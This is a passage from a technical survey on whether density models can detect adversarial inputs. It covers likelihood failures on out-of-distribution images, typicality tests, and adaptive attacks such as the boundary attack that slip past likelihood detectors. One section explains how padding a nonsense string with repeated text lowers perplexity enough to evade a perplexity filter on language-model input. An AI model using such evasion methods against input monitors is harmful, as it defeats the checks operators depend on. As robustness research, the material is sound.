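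With 500 dimensions and one error in a million, $-\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is 4.75 and $\sqrt{n}$ is 22.4, so the nearest error is on average at most about 0.21 radii away. With one error in a hundred, the limit is 0.10, so reducing the error rate by a factor of 10,000 only roughly doubles the limit.

### From spheres to photographs

Photographs are not spread evenly over a 500-dimensional sphere, and Gilmer and colleagues found that even MNIST digits don't follow the bound. They constructed a set that contains 1% of the digits but is, on average, 6.59 away from a digit. A classifier whose errors were all in that set would be hard to fool. But a real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 away. The geometry of the digits would have allowed a much more robust classifier, so something else must explain why the errors are so close.

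*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents the theorem as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain adversarial images by itself. The number of dimensions matters a great deal. If photographs of one class vary in only about 20 directions, as Salvatore and colleagues estimate, the formula puts the nearest error about half a radius away at a 1% error rate, though it is only a rough guide with so few dimensions. In Gilmer and colleagues' own experiments, the attack found no errors on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions.

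The theorem therefore does not prove that every image classifier has probable adversarial inputs close to every photograph. But the experiment refutes premise 1 as a general rule, because it found inputs that fool an extremely accurate classifier and have exactly the same density as ordinary data.

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) object in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* that this doesn't show that such inputs are undetectable. A detector uses the learned density, which may fall even where the true density stays the same. Suppose a generative classifier makes a mistake because it gives the input too low a likelihood under the correct class, without raising its likelihood under any other class. The total likelihood then drops, and the detector rejects the input.

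The objection is correct, but a defender could hardly rely on it, because it concerns a density model that is wrong in the same places as the classifier. A perfect density model placed in front of a separate classifier would let through all the adversarial points on the sphere. Fetaya and colleagues themselves constructed a case in which even a nearly perfect generative classifier fails to detect most successful attacks.

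A detector that scores the label as well as the point can do better. Points on the inner sphere never have the label "outer", so that combination has zero density, and a perfect joint model of points and labels would reject it.

### Attacks along the manifold

Stutz and colleagues looked for on-manifold adversarial inputs in more realistic images. They trained a separate autoencoder for each class. Their attack changes an image's code by a limited amount, then uses the decoder, the half of the autoencoder that rebuilds images, to turn the changed code into an image. On FONTS, they could also use the program that generated the images instead of a learned decoder.

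An attack like this might turn a "5" into a real "6", in which case "6" would be the right answer. Stutz and colleagues therefore count an image as adversarial only if its original label is still the most probable one under the true distribution. They try to ensure this by using a decoder that has only learned to draw the original class.

They found such images in all four datasets they tried: FONTS, EMNIST, pictures of clothing and photographs of celebrities' faces. The changes made sense to a person, such as removing the tail of a handwritten "8" or the collar of a pullover. These images were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial ones and usually required larger changes to the pixels. The evidence is strongest on FONTS, where the manifold is known. Most of the face images looked unrealistic because the decoder was too poor.

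Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial inputs are ordinary mistakes that an attacker has searched for. When they trained classifiers on more images, up to 40,000, the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together, while the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. More data therefore reduces errors within the data region but does little against attacks that leave it, which a density model is supposed to help detect. On the spheres, though, even a very large cut in the error rate moved the remaining errors only slightly further from typical data points.

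### Patterns that people do not notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, challenge the picture of adversarial changes as meaningless noise. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0.$$

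A useful feature is robust if it still tends to agree with the label after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image, and non-robust otherwise. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not penalise it for using non-robust features.

Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard classifier gave it a randomly chosen label, then used that label as the correct one. To a person, the new training images look mislabelled. A fresh network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. In a harsher version, all images from a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on what is visible in the pictures would misclassify ordinary test images. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The small changes must have contained patterns that also predict the label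 in natural photographs.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of the patterns are small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that not every adversarial image works this way. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how many do. They repeated the experiment with similar results, 62.0% and 33.4%. They then trained four more copies of a classifier from different random starting points and checked whether an image made to fool the original also changed the copies' outputs. If the outputs hardly changed, they attributed the error to a quirk of one network, which they call a bug.

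| Largest change per pixel value (ε) | Adversarial images with almost no effect on the copies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% |
| 3 | 39.6% |
| 5 | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.2% |

At ε = 8, the limit in most of the density experiments on CIFAR-10, nearly every successful attack used patterns that other networks had also learned from the data.

This doesn't disprove premise 1, because an image can combine common ingredients in an uncommon way. For example, dogs and cat textures are both familiar, but a photograph of a dog with the faint texture of a cat is rare. The PixelCNN detector caught nearly all ordinary attacks at ε = 8, so images of this kind can still receive a low score.

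Shamir and colleagues also show that the mislabelled training set is compatible with off-manifold attacks. In their account, the altered images form a slightly displaced copy of the manifold, with the cats shifted one way and the guacamole the other. A new network trained on these images bends its boundary around the copy, and the boundary ends up almost where the first network's was. The new network therefore works on ordinary images, although none of its training images lay on the original manifold.

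### Attackers with a reason to stay close

Attackers may want to keep their images near the data even when the target has no density-model defence. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) studies attacks prepared on a substitute model, and argues that the part of a change that moves an image off the data manifold exploits quirks of the substitute and does not help against the real target. It proposes passing the image through a simple operation at each step, such as resizing it or reducing the number of brightness levels, to suppress much of the off-manifold part. The resulting image stays within the usual limit on pixel changes.

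For images, Premise 1 is therefore true of most attacks that are not penalised for leaving the data region, but not of every input that fools a model. A classifier that makes mistakes on ordinary data also has errors inside the region, and an attacker can search for them. We do not know how often such an error lies within ε = 8 of a given photograph.

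## Whether learned likelihood falls where data are absent

Many inputs that fool a model are improbable, but a density detector can catch them only if its density model assigns them low density. Premise 2 is that the learned density is low wherever the true density is low. Researchers can test this premise without adversarial attacks by training a density model on one set of images and scoring images from a different set, which they call outliers or out-of-distribution data.

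### House numbers that outscore photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the normalizing flow Glow on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then used it to score SVHN's photographs of house numbers. They also trained a Glow on FashionMNIST's small greyscale pictures of clothing and used it to score handwritten digits. The table gives average bits per dimension, where lower values mean the images are more likely under the model.

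| Training data | Training images | New images of the same kind | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST clothing | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

In both cases, the outliers scored higher than the training images. The model trained on CIFAR-10 scored images of house numbers about 3,300 bits per image higher than CIFAR-10 photographs it had not seen. The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so a few extreme images can't explain the gap. A PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder behaved the same way. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows barely changed the result, and stopping the training early would not have helped, because the house numbers scored higher throughout training.

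The effect runs in one direction only. A Glow trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood, as premise 2 requires.

A detector that rejects images with low likelihood scores would accept nearly all the house-number images. A CIFAR-10 classifier has no correct label for them, so an attacker who could submit any image would only need to submit one that the detector accepts. The usual limit on pixel changes rules out this attack, but premise 2 has to hold for every input, including these images.

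### Smooth images and predictable pixels

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the gap by contrast. House numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have similar average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around the average. If a set of outliers $O$ and the training data $D$ have the same mean, then near that mean

$$\mathbb{E}_O[\ln q] - \mathbb{E}_D[\ln q] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left[\nabla^2 \ln q\,(\Sigma_O - \Sigma_D)\right],$$

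where $q$ is the learned density and the Σs are the covariance matrices. If $\ln q$ curves downwards in every direction, the set with less variance scores higher. The variances of the house numbers, summed over pixels, are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 in the three colour channels, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The full derivation covers only a simplified Glow that stretches every input by the same factor. Nalisnick and colleagues did confirm one of its predictions, that pulling pixel values towards mid-grey raises an image's likelihood.

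Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, propose a broader explanation, that density models assign high likelihood to simple images, whatever the images show. They averaged the pixels in images of random noise over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single colour. The likelihood rose as the blocks grew. They then compressed images from a dozen datasets with lossless formats such as PNG. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was below −0.9, so file size alone would have detected outliers about as well as the density model.

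They correct for this by subtracting the compressed size, $L(x)$, from the negative log-likelihood, with both in bits per dimension:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 q(x) - L(x).$$

The table shows the AUROC for telling various outliers from CIFAR-10 photographs, where 0.5 is chance.

| Outliers | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
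| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs of other objects) | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet (varied photographs) | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Correcting likelihood for complexity works well on outliers that are much simpler than the training data. It helps much less with ordinary photographs of subjects not in the training data, which are closer to what an attacker submits. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods diffusion models assign.

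Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, examined the layers of flows to find out why they assign high likelihood to images unlike their training data. A typical layer keeps half the pixels, in a checkerboard pattern, and uses them to predict the other half. It subtracts the prediction and stretches what remains. Stretching raises the likelihood, but only if the remainder is small enough to stay near the centre of the Gaussian. The likelihood is therefore high whenever the layer can predict pixels from their neighbours. Layers trained only on images of clothing could also predict pixels in handwritten digits, because in both kinds of image a pixel surrounded by black is usually black.

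This suggests that an attacker could evade such a detector by making pixels easier to predict from their neighbours, which raises the score whatever the change does to the classifier.

Kirichenko and colleagues also prove that the training objective doesn't prevent high density away from the training images. For any bounded density, we can draw balls around the training images so small that together they hold less than half the probability. We can then keep the density inside those balls unchanged and move the rest of the probability into equally small balls around chosen outliers. The training likelihood stays the same, but the density at the outliers can be made as high as we like by shrinking the balls. This model would fail on new photographs, because it gives them zero density, but it shows that something other than the training likelihood, mainly the network's design, has to determine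 which unseen images score well.

Kirichenko and colleagues showed that the flows could separate CIFAR-10 from house numbers when trained to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of house numbers. Training on features from an image classifier instead of pixels also helped. A flow trained on CIFAR-10's features gave house numbers a lower average likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs, but the likelihoods of the two sets still overlapped a lot, with an AUROC of 73%.

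### Dense regions that almost never produce a sample

High density at a point does not mean that samples often fall near it. Take a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image. At distance $r$ from the origin, the log-density is

$$-1536\ln(2\pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}r^2.$$

For a sample from a 3,072-dimensional standard Gaussian, the squared distance from the origin is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates that average 1 each. It is therefore close to 3,072, and the distance is close to 55. This makes the log-density at the origin about 1,536 nats higher than at a typical sample, while the standard deviation of the samples' log-densities is only about 39 nats.

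Almost no samples fall near the origin, because the volume there is so small. Halving a ball's radius divides its volume by $2^{3072}$, while the density rises toward the origin by a factor of at most $e^{1536}$, or about $2^{2216}$, which is too little to compensate. The ball of radius 27.5 therefore holds less than $2^{-856}$ of the probability in the ball of radius 55.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that house numbers resemble the origin in this example, in that they have high density but lie outside the typical set. Their test checks whether a group of $N$ inputs has an ordinary average score:

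$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln q(x_n) + H\right| \leq t,$$

where $-H$ is the average log-likelihood of legitimate data and $t$ is a tolerance. For a single image, this amounts to adding an upper threshold to the usual lower one. The test detected several of the outlier sets that plain likelihood had missed.

As with the PixelCNN, an adaptive attacker can get past an upper threshold by aiming for an ordinary score. An ordinary photograph usually has such a score already, so an attack that starts from one only has to keep the score in that range.

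A point can have an ordinary log-density without resembling a sample. Under a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the point whose coordinates all equal 1 lies exactly $\sqrt{3072}$ from the origin and has exactly the average log-density. It therefore passes the test, even though a real sample's coordinates would be scattered around zero. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, use this kind of difference. They map an image to a flow's noise space and test whether the result looks like a draw from the noise distribution, rather than checking only its density. They report that this works on single images and does not favour simple ones. An attacker could still look for an input whose noise passes the new test.

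Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that some version of this problem affects every test. A test reduces each input to a number, and many different distributions of inputs produce the same distribution of numbers. For example, take samples from a two-dimensional normal distribution and move each one onto a diagonal line, keeping its distance from the centre. The samples now follow a different distribution, but their log-densities under the original one are unchanged, so a test based on density does no better than chance, even if it uses the exact true density. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises relying on one or a few summary numbers, and its method keeps the likelihoods from many points inside its density model. However, the method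 tests batches of inputs, and a defender often has to judge one at a time.

### Whether the density models are wrong

Zhang and colleagues reject the typical-set explanation. They argue that nobody would expect CIFAR-10's source to produce a house number, even after unlimited sampling, so the true density for such images is zero and any high score is a model error. They acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption.

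A very small error in a density model can make outliers more likely than natural images. Zhang and colleagues imagine a million equally likely natural images and 10,000 outliers that never occur. A model that wrongly moves 1% of the probability to the outliers gives each of them slightly more than it gives a natural image. Its log-likelihood on natural images falls by only 0.01 nats, and 99% of what it generates is still correct. With 100 outliers, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to rank them above natural images.

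Real images allow far more extreme cases. There are only $2^{24}$ single-colour images with three 8-bit colour values. If a model spread $2^{-1000}$ of its probability equally over them, each would score 0.33 bits per dimension, compared with about 3.5 for an average photograph. The Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained gave such images 0.589 bits per dimension, though in practice it would never generate one.

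This score may not be wrong. A photograph taken with the lens cap on is black, and surely more than one in $2^{1000}$ photographs is taken that way. Whether the score is an error depends on whether "the true distribution" includes all photographs or only those that CIFAR-10's compilers would have accepted. For the same reason, *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) cautions that failures of this kind don't prove that a density model is badly calibrated. The paper generalises the typicality test and finds that the new version works well on the standard comparisons using existing models.

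In other cases, the model is clearly at fault. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives an example in which the best-fitting normal distribution peaks at zero, which the true distribution hardly ever produces. This would happen with data clustered tightly around −1 and +1.

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain the high scores by the local dimension, the number of directions in which the model lets an image vary. They give a three-dimensional example with two Gaussians. If one is a flat sheet of width 1 and thickness $10^{-7}$, and the other is a rod of length 1 and the same thickness, the rod can hold only a millionth of the probability and still have ten times the sheet's peak density, because its volume is so small. Simple images, like the rod, vary in fewer directions.

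Kamkari and colleagues therefore reject an image if either its likelihood or its estimated local dimension is low. The table gives AUROCs for a normalizing flow and includes their test of the compression-based correction.

| Training data | Outliers | Likelihood | Compression-based correction | Likelihood and local dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.063 | 0.835 | 0.936 |
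| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.391 | 0.479 | 0.655 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.771 | 0.987 |
| House numbers | Celebrity faces | 0.996 | 0.639 | 0.996 |

Using local dimension alongside likelihood raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.064 to 0.944 for a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. The compression-based correction made detection worse in the two cases where plain likelihood already worked. The new method can't score below plain likelihood, because its AUROC uses the best pair of thresholds at each false positive rate, and one option is to ignore the local dimension. A defender who has never seen the outliers would have to choose the pair without knowing which is best.

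Kamkari and colleagues disagree with Zhang and colleagues that the model fits poorly, because images the model generates also score lower than the outliers. But this is also true in the million-image example, where nearly everything the model generates is a natural image and each natural image is less probable than an outlier. Both accounts describe a region with high density but almost no probability.

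*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) explains the same pattern through entropy, a measure of how varied a set of inputs is. For any set of outliers $O$,

$$\mathbb{E}_O[\ln q] = -H(O) - \mathrm{KL}(O \,\|\, q),$$

where $H(O)$ is the entropy of the outliers and the last term is their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model. Even if the model describes the outliers badly, they can score well on average if their entropy is low enough. The paper shows that increasing the outliers' entropy improves detection and confirms this on ten pairs of datasets.

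### Repetitive text

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) found a similar problem in language models, which tend to give repetition loops a high probability although people rarely write them. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on models that transcribe documents, summarises the result as showing that a phrase becomes more probable each time it is repeated. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) measured a milder form of the bias. It found that 62% of the next tokens a model predicted had already appeared in the previous 128 words, compared with 49% of the tokens people had actually written.

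Holtzman and colleagues found that human writing had a much lower probability per token than text from beam search, a method that searches for highly probable continuations. They conjecture that this is a property of language itself, because people avoid stating the obvious. They doubt that larger models trained in the same way would remove the difference.

A single repetitive text may be more probable than any particular paragraph of ordinary prose, since there are so many possible paragraphs, so its high score, like the black photograph's, need not be a mistake. But an attacker can use repetition as padding to get past a perplexity filter. Suppose a 20-token nonsense string has an average surprisal of 9 nats, for a perplexity of about 8,100. Adding 180 tokens of ordinary text at 4 nats each lowers the perplexity of the whole to 90. Adding 180 tokens of a repeated phrase at 0.1 nats each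 lowers it to 2.7. A filter that scores short windows of text could still find the string, and one that also rejects text with very low perplexity would flag the padding.

### Density depends on the coordinates

So far, the explanations treat the true density as a fixed standard that a model meets or misses. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, question the standard. An image can have many equivalent representations, and each gives it a different density. If an invertible function $f$ converts one representation into another, then

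$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1}.$$

The density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together.

If pixel values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, all images have the same density. Storing the square of each value instead loses no information, but it changes the density for a pixel with original value $x$ to $1/(2x)$. An original value of 0.1 then has nine times the density of 0.9. For an image with 3,072 pixel values, a dark image with every original value at 0.1 has $9^{3072}$ times the density of a bright one with every value at 0.9.

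Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of representation can give every point almost any density you choose. One construction makes the density the same everywhere, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can identify outliers. Another swaps the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Even a defender who knows the true density perfectly therefore needs a reason to prefer one representation before using density to identify outliers.

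Their example with coloured pixels shows the problem without a change of representation. Nearly all the pixels are close to black, and about one in 1,000 is white. The white pixels occupy a thousandth of the volume of the near-black ones, so the two groups have equal density. (The paper prints the white share as $1001^{-3}$, but the densities match only if it is 1/1001.) A density test accepts the white pixels and rejects a rarer dark grey that people would hardly notice.

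Zhang and colleagues reply that a point with zero density keeps zero density in every representation, so outliers that the data distribution can never produce remain detectable. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even slight Gaussian noise in the data makes the density positive everywhere. The argument about representation applies less directly to a PixelCNN or a language model, because these models assign probabilities to discrete inputs, and relabelling those inputs does not change their probabilities. However, choices such as how to divide text into tokens still affect what counts as the same input.

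Le Lan and Dinh recommend comparing two densities, one for legitimate inputs and one for the expected outliers. The ratio of the two is the same in every representation. The compression-based correction uses such a ratio, with the compressor as the model of the outliers. Scoring by likelihood alone assumes that outliers are uniform in the chosen representation. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that likelihood is the best possible score if this assumption holds. They also trained a diffusion model on a classifier's features to test whether pixels are a particularly bad representation. Adversarial images are very far from uniform in pixel space, because an attacker places them next to natural ones.

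### A nearly perfect model with confident errors

A defender might hope that these problems disappear as density models improve. The nearly perfect generative classifier that Fetaya and colleagues constructed shows why they might not. Its inputs belong to two classes, A and B, which are equally common, here in 3,072 dimensions:

- Class A puts 0.1% of its inputs in a ball of radius 1 and the rest in a thin shell around it, between radius 1 and 1.01.
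- Class B puts one input in a million in the same ball and the rest between radius 2 and 3.

Inputs are spread evenly within each region. The model matches the distribution of class B exactly, but for class A it spreads probability evenly over the ball and shell together. Since $1.01^{3072}$ is about $1.9 \times 10^{13}$, the ball takes up almost none of their combined volume.

| Distance from the centre | True share of inputs | Model's share | Usual true class | Model's answer |
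|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.05% | 0.00005% | A | B |
| 1 to 1.01 | 49.95% | 50% | A | A |
| 2 to 3 | 50% | 50% | B | B |

The model is wrong only about the ball and is 99.95% accurate. Writing $V$ for $1.01^{3072}$ and $\lambda_1$ for class A's 0.1%, the divergence from the true distribution $p$ to the model $q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\lambda_1\ln(\lambda_1 V) + (1-\lambda_1)\ln\frac{(1-\lambda_1)V}{V-1}\right] \approx 0.011 \text{ nats}.$$

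In the other direction, the divergence is about 0.0005 nats. (Maximum likelihood minimises the divergence from data to model, which one parenthesis in the paper reverses.)

An attacker can take any input from the shell, which contains almost half of all inputs, and move it by at most 0.01 into the ball. Its true class is still almost certainly A, but under the model B is now about 19 million times as likely as A. The model's density also rises by about 16.8 nats, so a detector that rejects low-density inputs is even less likely to reject it. Scoring the input together with the predicted label doesn't help, because that score rises by the same amount.

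The true density rises too, by about 23.7 nats. The example therefore contradicts premise 1 more directly than premise 2, because the misclassified inputs lie in the densest part of the space, and the model's density there is about a thousand times too low. The example rules out a guarantee based on a small average error, because the ball holds so few inputs that errors there barely raise the average, yet it lies within 0.01 of half the data.

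Fetaya and colleagues do not claim that photographs have this geometry. Current image models are also far less accurate than the model in the example. The small Glow that Nalisnick and colleagues trained scored 0.11 bits per dimension worse than the original Glow on CIFAR-10, so its divergence from the true distribution must be at least about 230 nats. That is roughly 20,000 times the figure in the example.

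### Guarantees far from the data

Guarantees are possible for inputs far enough from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that ReLU classifiers, a common kind, are almost always very confident there. These networks are piecewise linear, so an input moving away from the data in a straight line eventually enters a last linear region. There, the logits change at a constant rate, and the gap between the largest logit and the others usually grows without limit.

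Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, correct this by training a classifier together with two density estimates, one for legitimate inputs and one for outliers. Let $r(x)$ be the probability, according to the two estimates, that $x$ is legitimate. With $K$ labels and no preference among them for outliers, the final probability of label $y$ is

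$$r(x)\,c(y \mid x) + \frac{1 - r(x)}{K},$$

where $c(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's own answer. They control the density estimates so that $r(x)$ provably becomes small far from the training data. With ten labels, the system's confidence there falls towards 10%, whatever the classifier's answer. Ordinary flows and PixelCNNs come with no such guarantee.

A guarantee of low confidence far from the training data limits the damage from inputs unlike anything in that data, but not from small changes to ordinary inputs. The system has to stay confident on legitimate images it has never seen, so the low-confidence region can begin only some way beyond the training images. An attacker starts from one of those legitimate images and, with ε = 8, moves it a Euclidean distance of at most 1.74, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. In the ball-and-shell example, the misclassified inputs lie among the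 data, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

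## How little of an input's likelihood concerns its label

Even where the learned density falls, a detector can use the drop only if it exceeds the ordinary differences in density between legitimate inputs (premise 3). Attackers unaware of the PixelCNN lowered the score enough for it to catch 99.7% of their images. But very little of that drop can have come from the wrong label, because the label accounts for only a tiny part of an image's likelihood. An attacker who avoids adding improbable noise can therefore change the label while barely lowering the likelihood.

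### Twenty bits against five thousand

A generative classifier makes the label's part easy to measure, because it computes a separate log-likelihood for the image under each label. With $C$ equally common labels, Fetaya and colleagues note that the correct label has a probability of at least $1-\delta$ if its log-likelihood exceeds every other label's by

$$\ln C + \ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}.$$

For ten labels and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, this is 2.3 + 11.5 = 13.8 nats, or 20 bits. The paper prints "about 6", which is the value in base-10 logarithms. A classifier can therefore assign a 99.999% probability to a photograph showing a truck while scoring it only 20 bits lower as an airplane.

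A 20-bit drop in log-likelihood from a wrong label is only 0.0065 bits per dimension when spread over 3,072 pixel values. If the average truck photograph scores 3.02 bits per dimension with its correct label, it scores 3.03 with the label "airplane". Uesato and colleagues set the cut-off for their PixelCNN at 4.68, which would accept both. That cut-off is about 5,100 bits below the average log-likelihood, roughly 250 times the drop from the wrong label. The comparison is illustrative, because that PixelCNN was not a generative classifier, but a more exact figure would hardly narrow the gap.

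The wrong label may make an image a million times less probable, but the probabilities of legitimate images differ by factors of $2^{5100}$, so a factor of a million ($2^{20}$) is too small to detect. This weakens the argument for scoring the image and the label together.

A detector could reject the mislabelled truck if the model put the two labels 5,100 bits apart, but training gives the model no reason to do so. The training loss splits into two parts:

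$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}[-\log q(x)] + \mathbb{E}[-\log q(y \mid x)].$$

For a model that ignores the image and gives all ten labels equal probability, the second part is $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits. That is 0.001 bits per dimension, too small to appear in the two decimals that papers usually report. Perfect knowledge of the label would remove only those 3.3 bits. If a model always separated the labels by 5,100 bits, the second part would be about 5,100 bits each time it favoured the wrong label, so its average would be lower than 3.3 bits only if it made fewer than one mistake in about 1,500 images. The best classifier that Fetaya and colleagues built from a normalizing flow misclassified about one in six CIFAR-10 images.

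### One word among fifty

The same arithmetic applies to text. Suppose a message has 50 tokens with an average surprisal of 4 nats, which gives a perplexity of $e^4$, or 54.6. If someone changes "you may now share the file" to "you may not share the file", and the new word has a surprisal 3 nats higher than the old one, the average rises to 4.06 nats and the perplexity to 58.0, although the sentence now means the opposite.

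To see how small that rise is, suppose also that the surprisal of individual tokens has a standard deviation of 3 nats and that tokens are independent. The average over 50 tokens then has a standard deviation of 0.42 nats, so messages within one standard deviation of the mean have perplexities from 36 to 83. In general, a change that costs $c$ nats in a text of $n$ tokens moves the average by

$$\frac{c/n}{s/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{c}{s\sqrt{n}}$$

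standard deviations, where $s$ is the standard deviation for one token. This is 0.14 for the whole message and 0.32 for a window of ten tokens. Short windows make the change easier to see, but it still falls well within the ordinary range. All these figures are illustrative. In real text, neighbouring tokens tend to be hard or easy to predict together, which would widen the ordinary range further.

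### Good density models that classify badly

Fetaya and colleagues trained several generative classifiers on CIFAR-10 to see how likelihood and accuracy relate. Most were versions of Glow in which each label had its own Gaussian in the flow's noise space.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | Likelihood only | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Glow | Extra weight on the label | 83.2% | 3.54 |
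| Glow | Label given its own few dimensions, with extra weight | 84.0% | 3.53 |
| PixelCNN++ | Likelihood only | 25.5% | 3.05 |
| PixelCNN++ | Extra weight on the label | 85.8% | 3.34 |

The PixelCNN++ trained for likelihood alone had the best likelihood of the five models and the lowest classification accuracy. Raising its accuracy to 86% lowered its log-likelihood by 0.29 bits per dimension, or about 890 bits per image, although the label carries at most 3.3 bits of information.

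Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues avoided this trade-off in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021), where their diffusion model reached 95.0% accuracy with 3.11 bits per dimension.

Fetaya and colleagues compared each test image's likelihood under its correct label with its likelihood under the most probable wrong label. The difference was much smaller than the variation in likelihood from image to image, so even an accurate generative classifier could not reject images paired with wrong labels as outliers.

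### Attacks that travel between photographs

They then attacked the classifiers and their likelihood detectors with two methods. The Carlini–Wagner attack follows gradients, and its adaptive version adds a penalty like the one Carlini and Wagner had used against kernel density. The boundary attack, which uses no gradients, starts from an image that already gets the wrong label and moves it towards the target photograph while keeping the label wrong.

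Fetaya and colleagues made the boundary attack adaptive by treating rejection as an eleventh label, "non-image". The detector rejected the random static that the attack had previously started from, so they started from a real image of another class. The table shows how often each attack fooled the classifier without being detected, for two versions of Glow.

| Images | Attack | Unaware of the detector | Adaptive |
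|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 0–1% | 14–17% |
| MNIST | Boundary | 36–43% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 3–6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary | 67–72% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the adaptive boundary attack succeeded every time with changes of Euclidean length 0.13 or less (for pixel values from 0 to 1), under a tenth of the length that ε = 8 permits. The detector was unusually strict, with a cut-off of 4.0 bits per dimension that rejected 21.4% of real test images.

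The adaptive Carlini–Wagner attack had little success on either dataset, even though it used gradients. The difference in scale is again a possible reason, since the attack has to balance a label term of a few nats against a likelihood term that can run to thousands. Badly balanced terms had already weakened Carlini and Wagner's first attack on a combined detector. A defender who tested only with this attack would have concluded that the CIFAR-10 classifiers were robust. Fetaya and colleagues point out that Li and colleagues reported similar robustness without trying the boundary attack.

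The adaptive attack's 0% success rate on MNIST makes the detector look more robust than it was, because a version of the same attack that didn't account for the detector got 36–43% of images past it. Adversarial digits that evaded the detector therefore existed, but the adaptive attack failed to find them.

Fetaya and colleagues suspected that it failed because of what lies between two digits. They took pairs of real images from different classes and blended them in varying proportions,

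$$x_\alpha = \alpha x_1 + (1-\alpha)x_0,$$

with 100 values of α for each pair. On MNIST, the likelihood fell as the blend moved away from the real digits, and only 0.5% of the 1,487 pairs stayed above the cut-off all the way. On CIFAR-10, every blend of all 1,179 pairs passed. The blends were even slightly more probable on average than the photographs, and the predicted label changed smoothly from one class to the other. An attacker could walk from a truck to an airplane without once setting off the detector.

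The high scores fit the earlier finding that density models assign higher likelihoods to images with little contrast, since an even blend of two unrelated photographs has about half their variance. Blended digits probably stand out because they contain grey areas, while real digits are almost entirely black or white.

### Digits on photographic backgrounds

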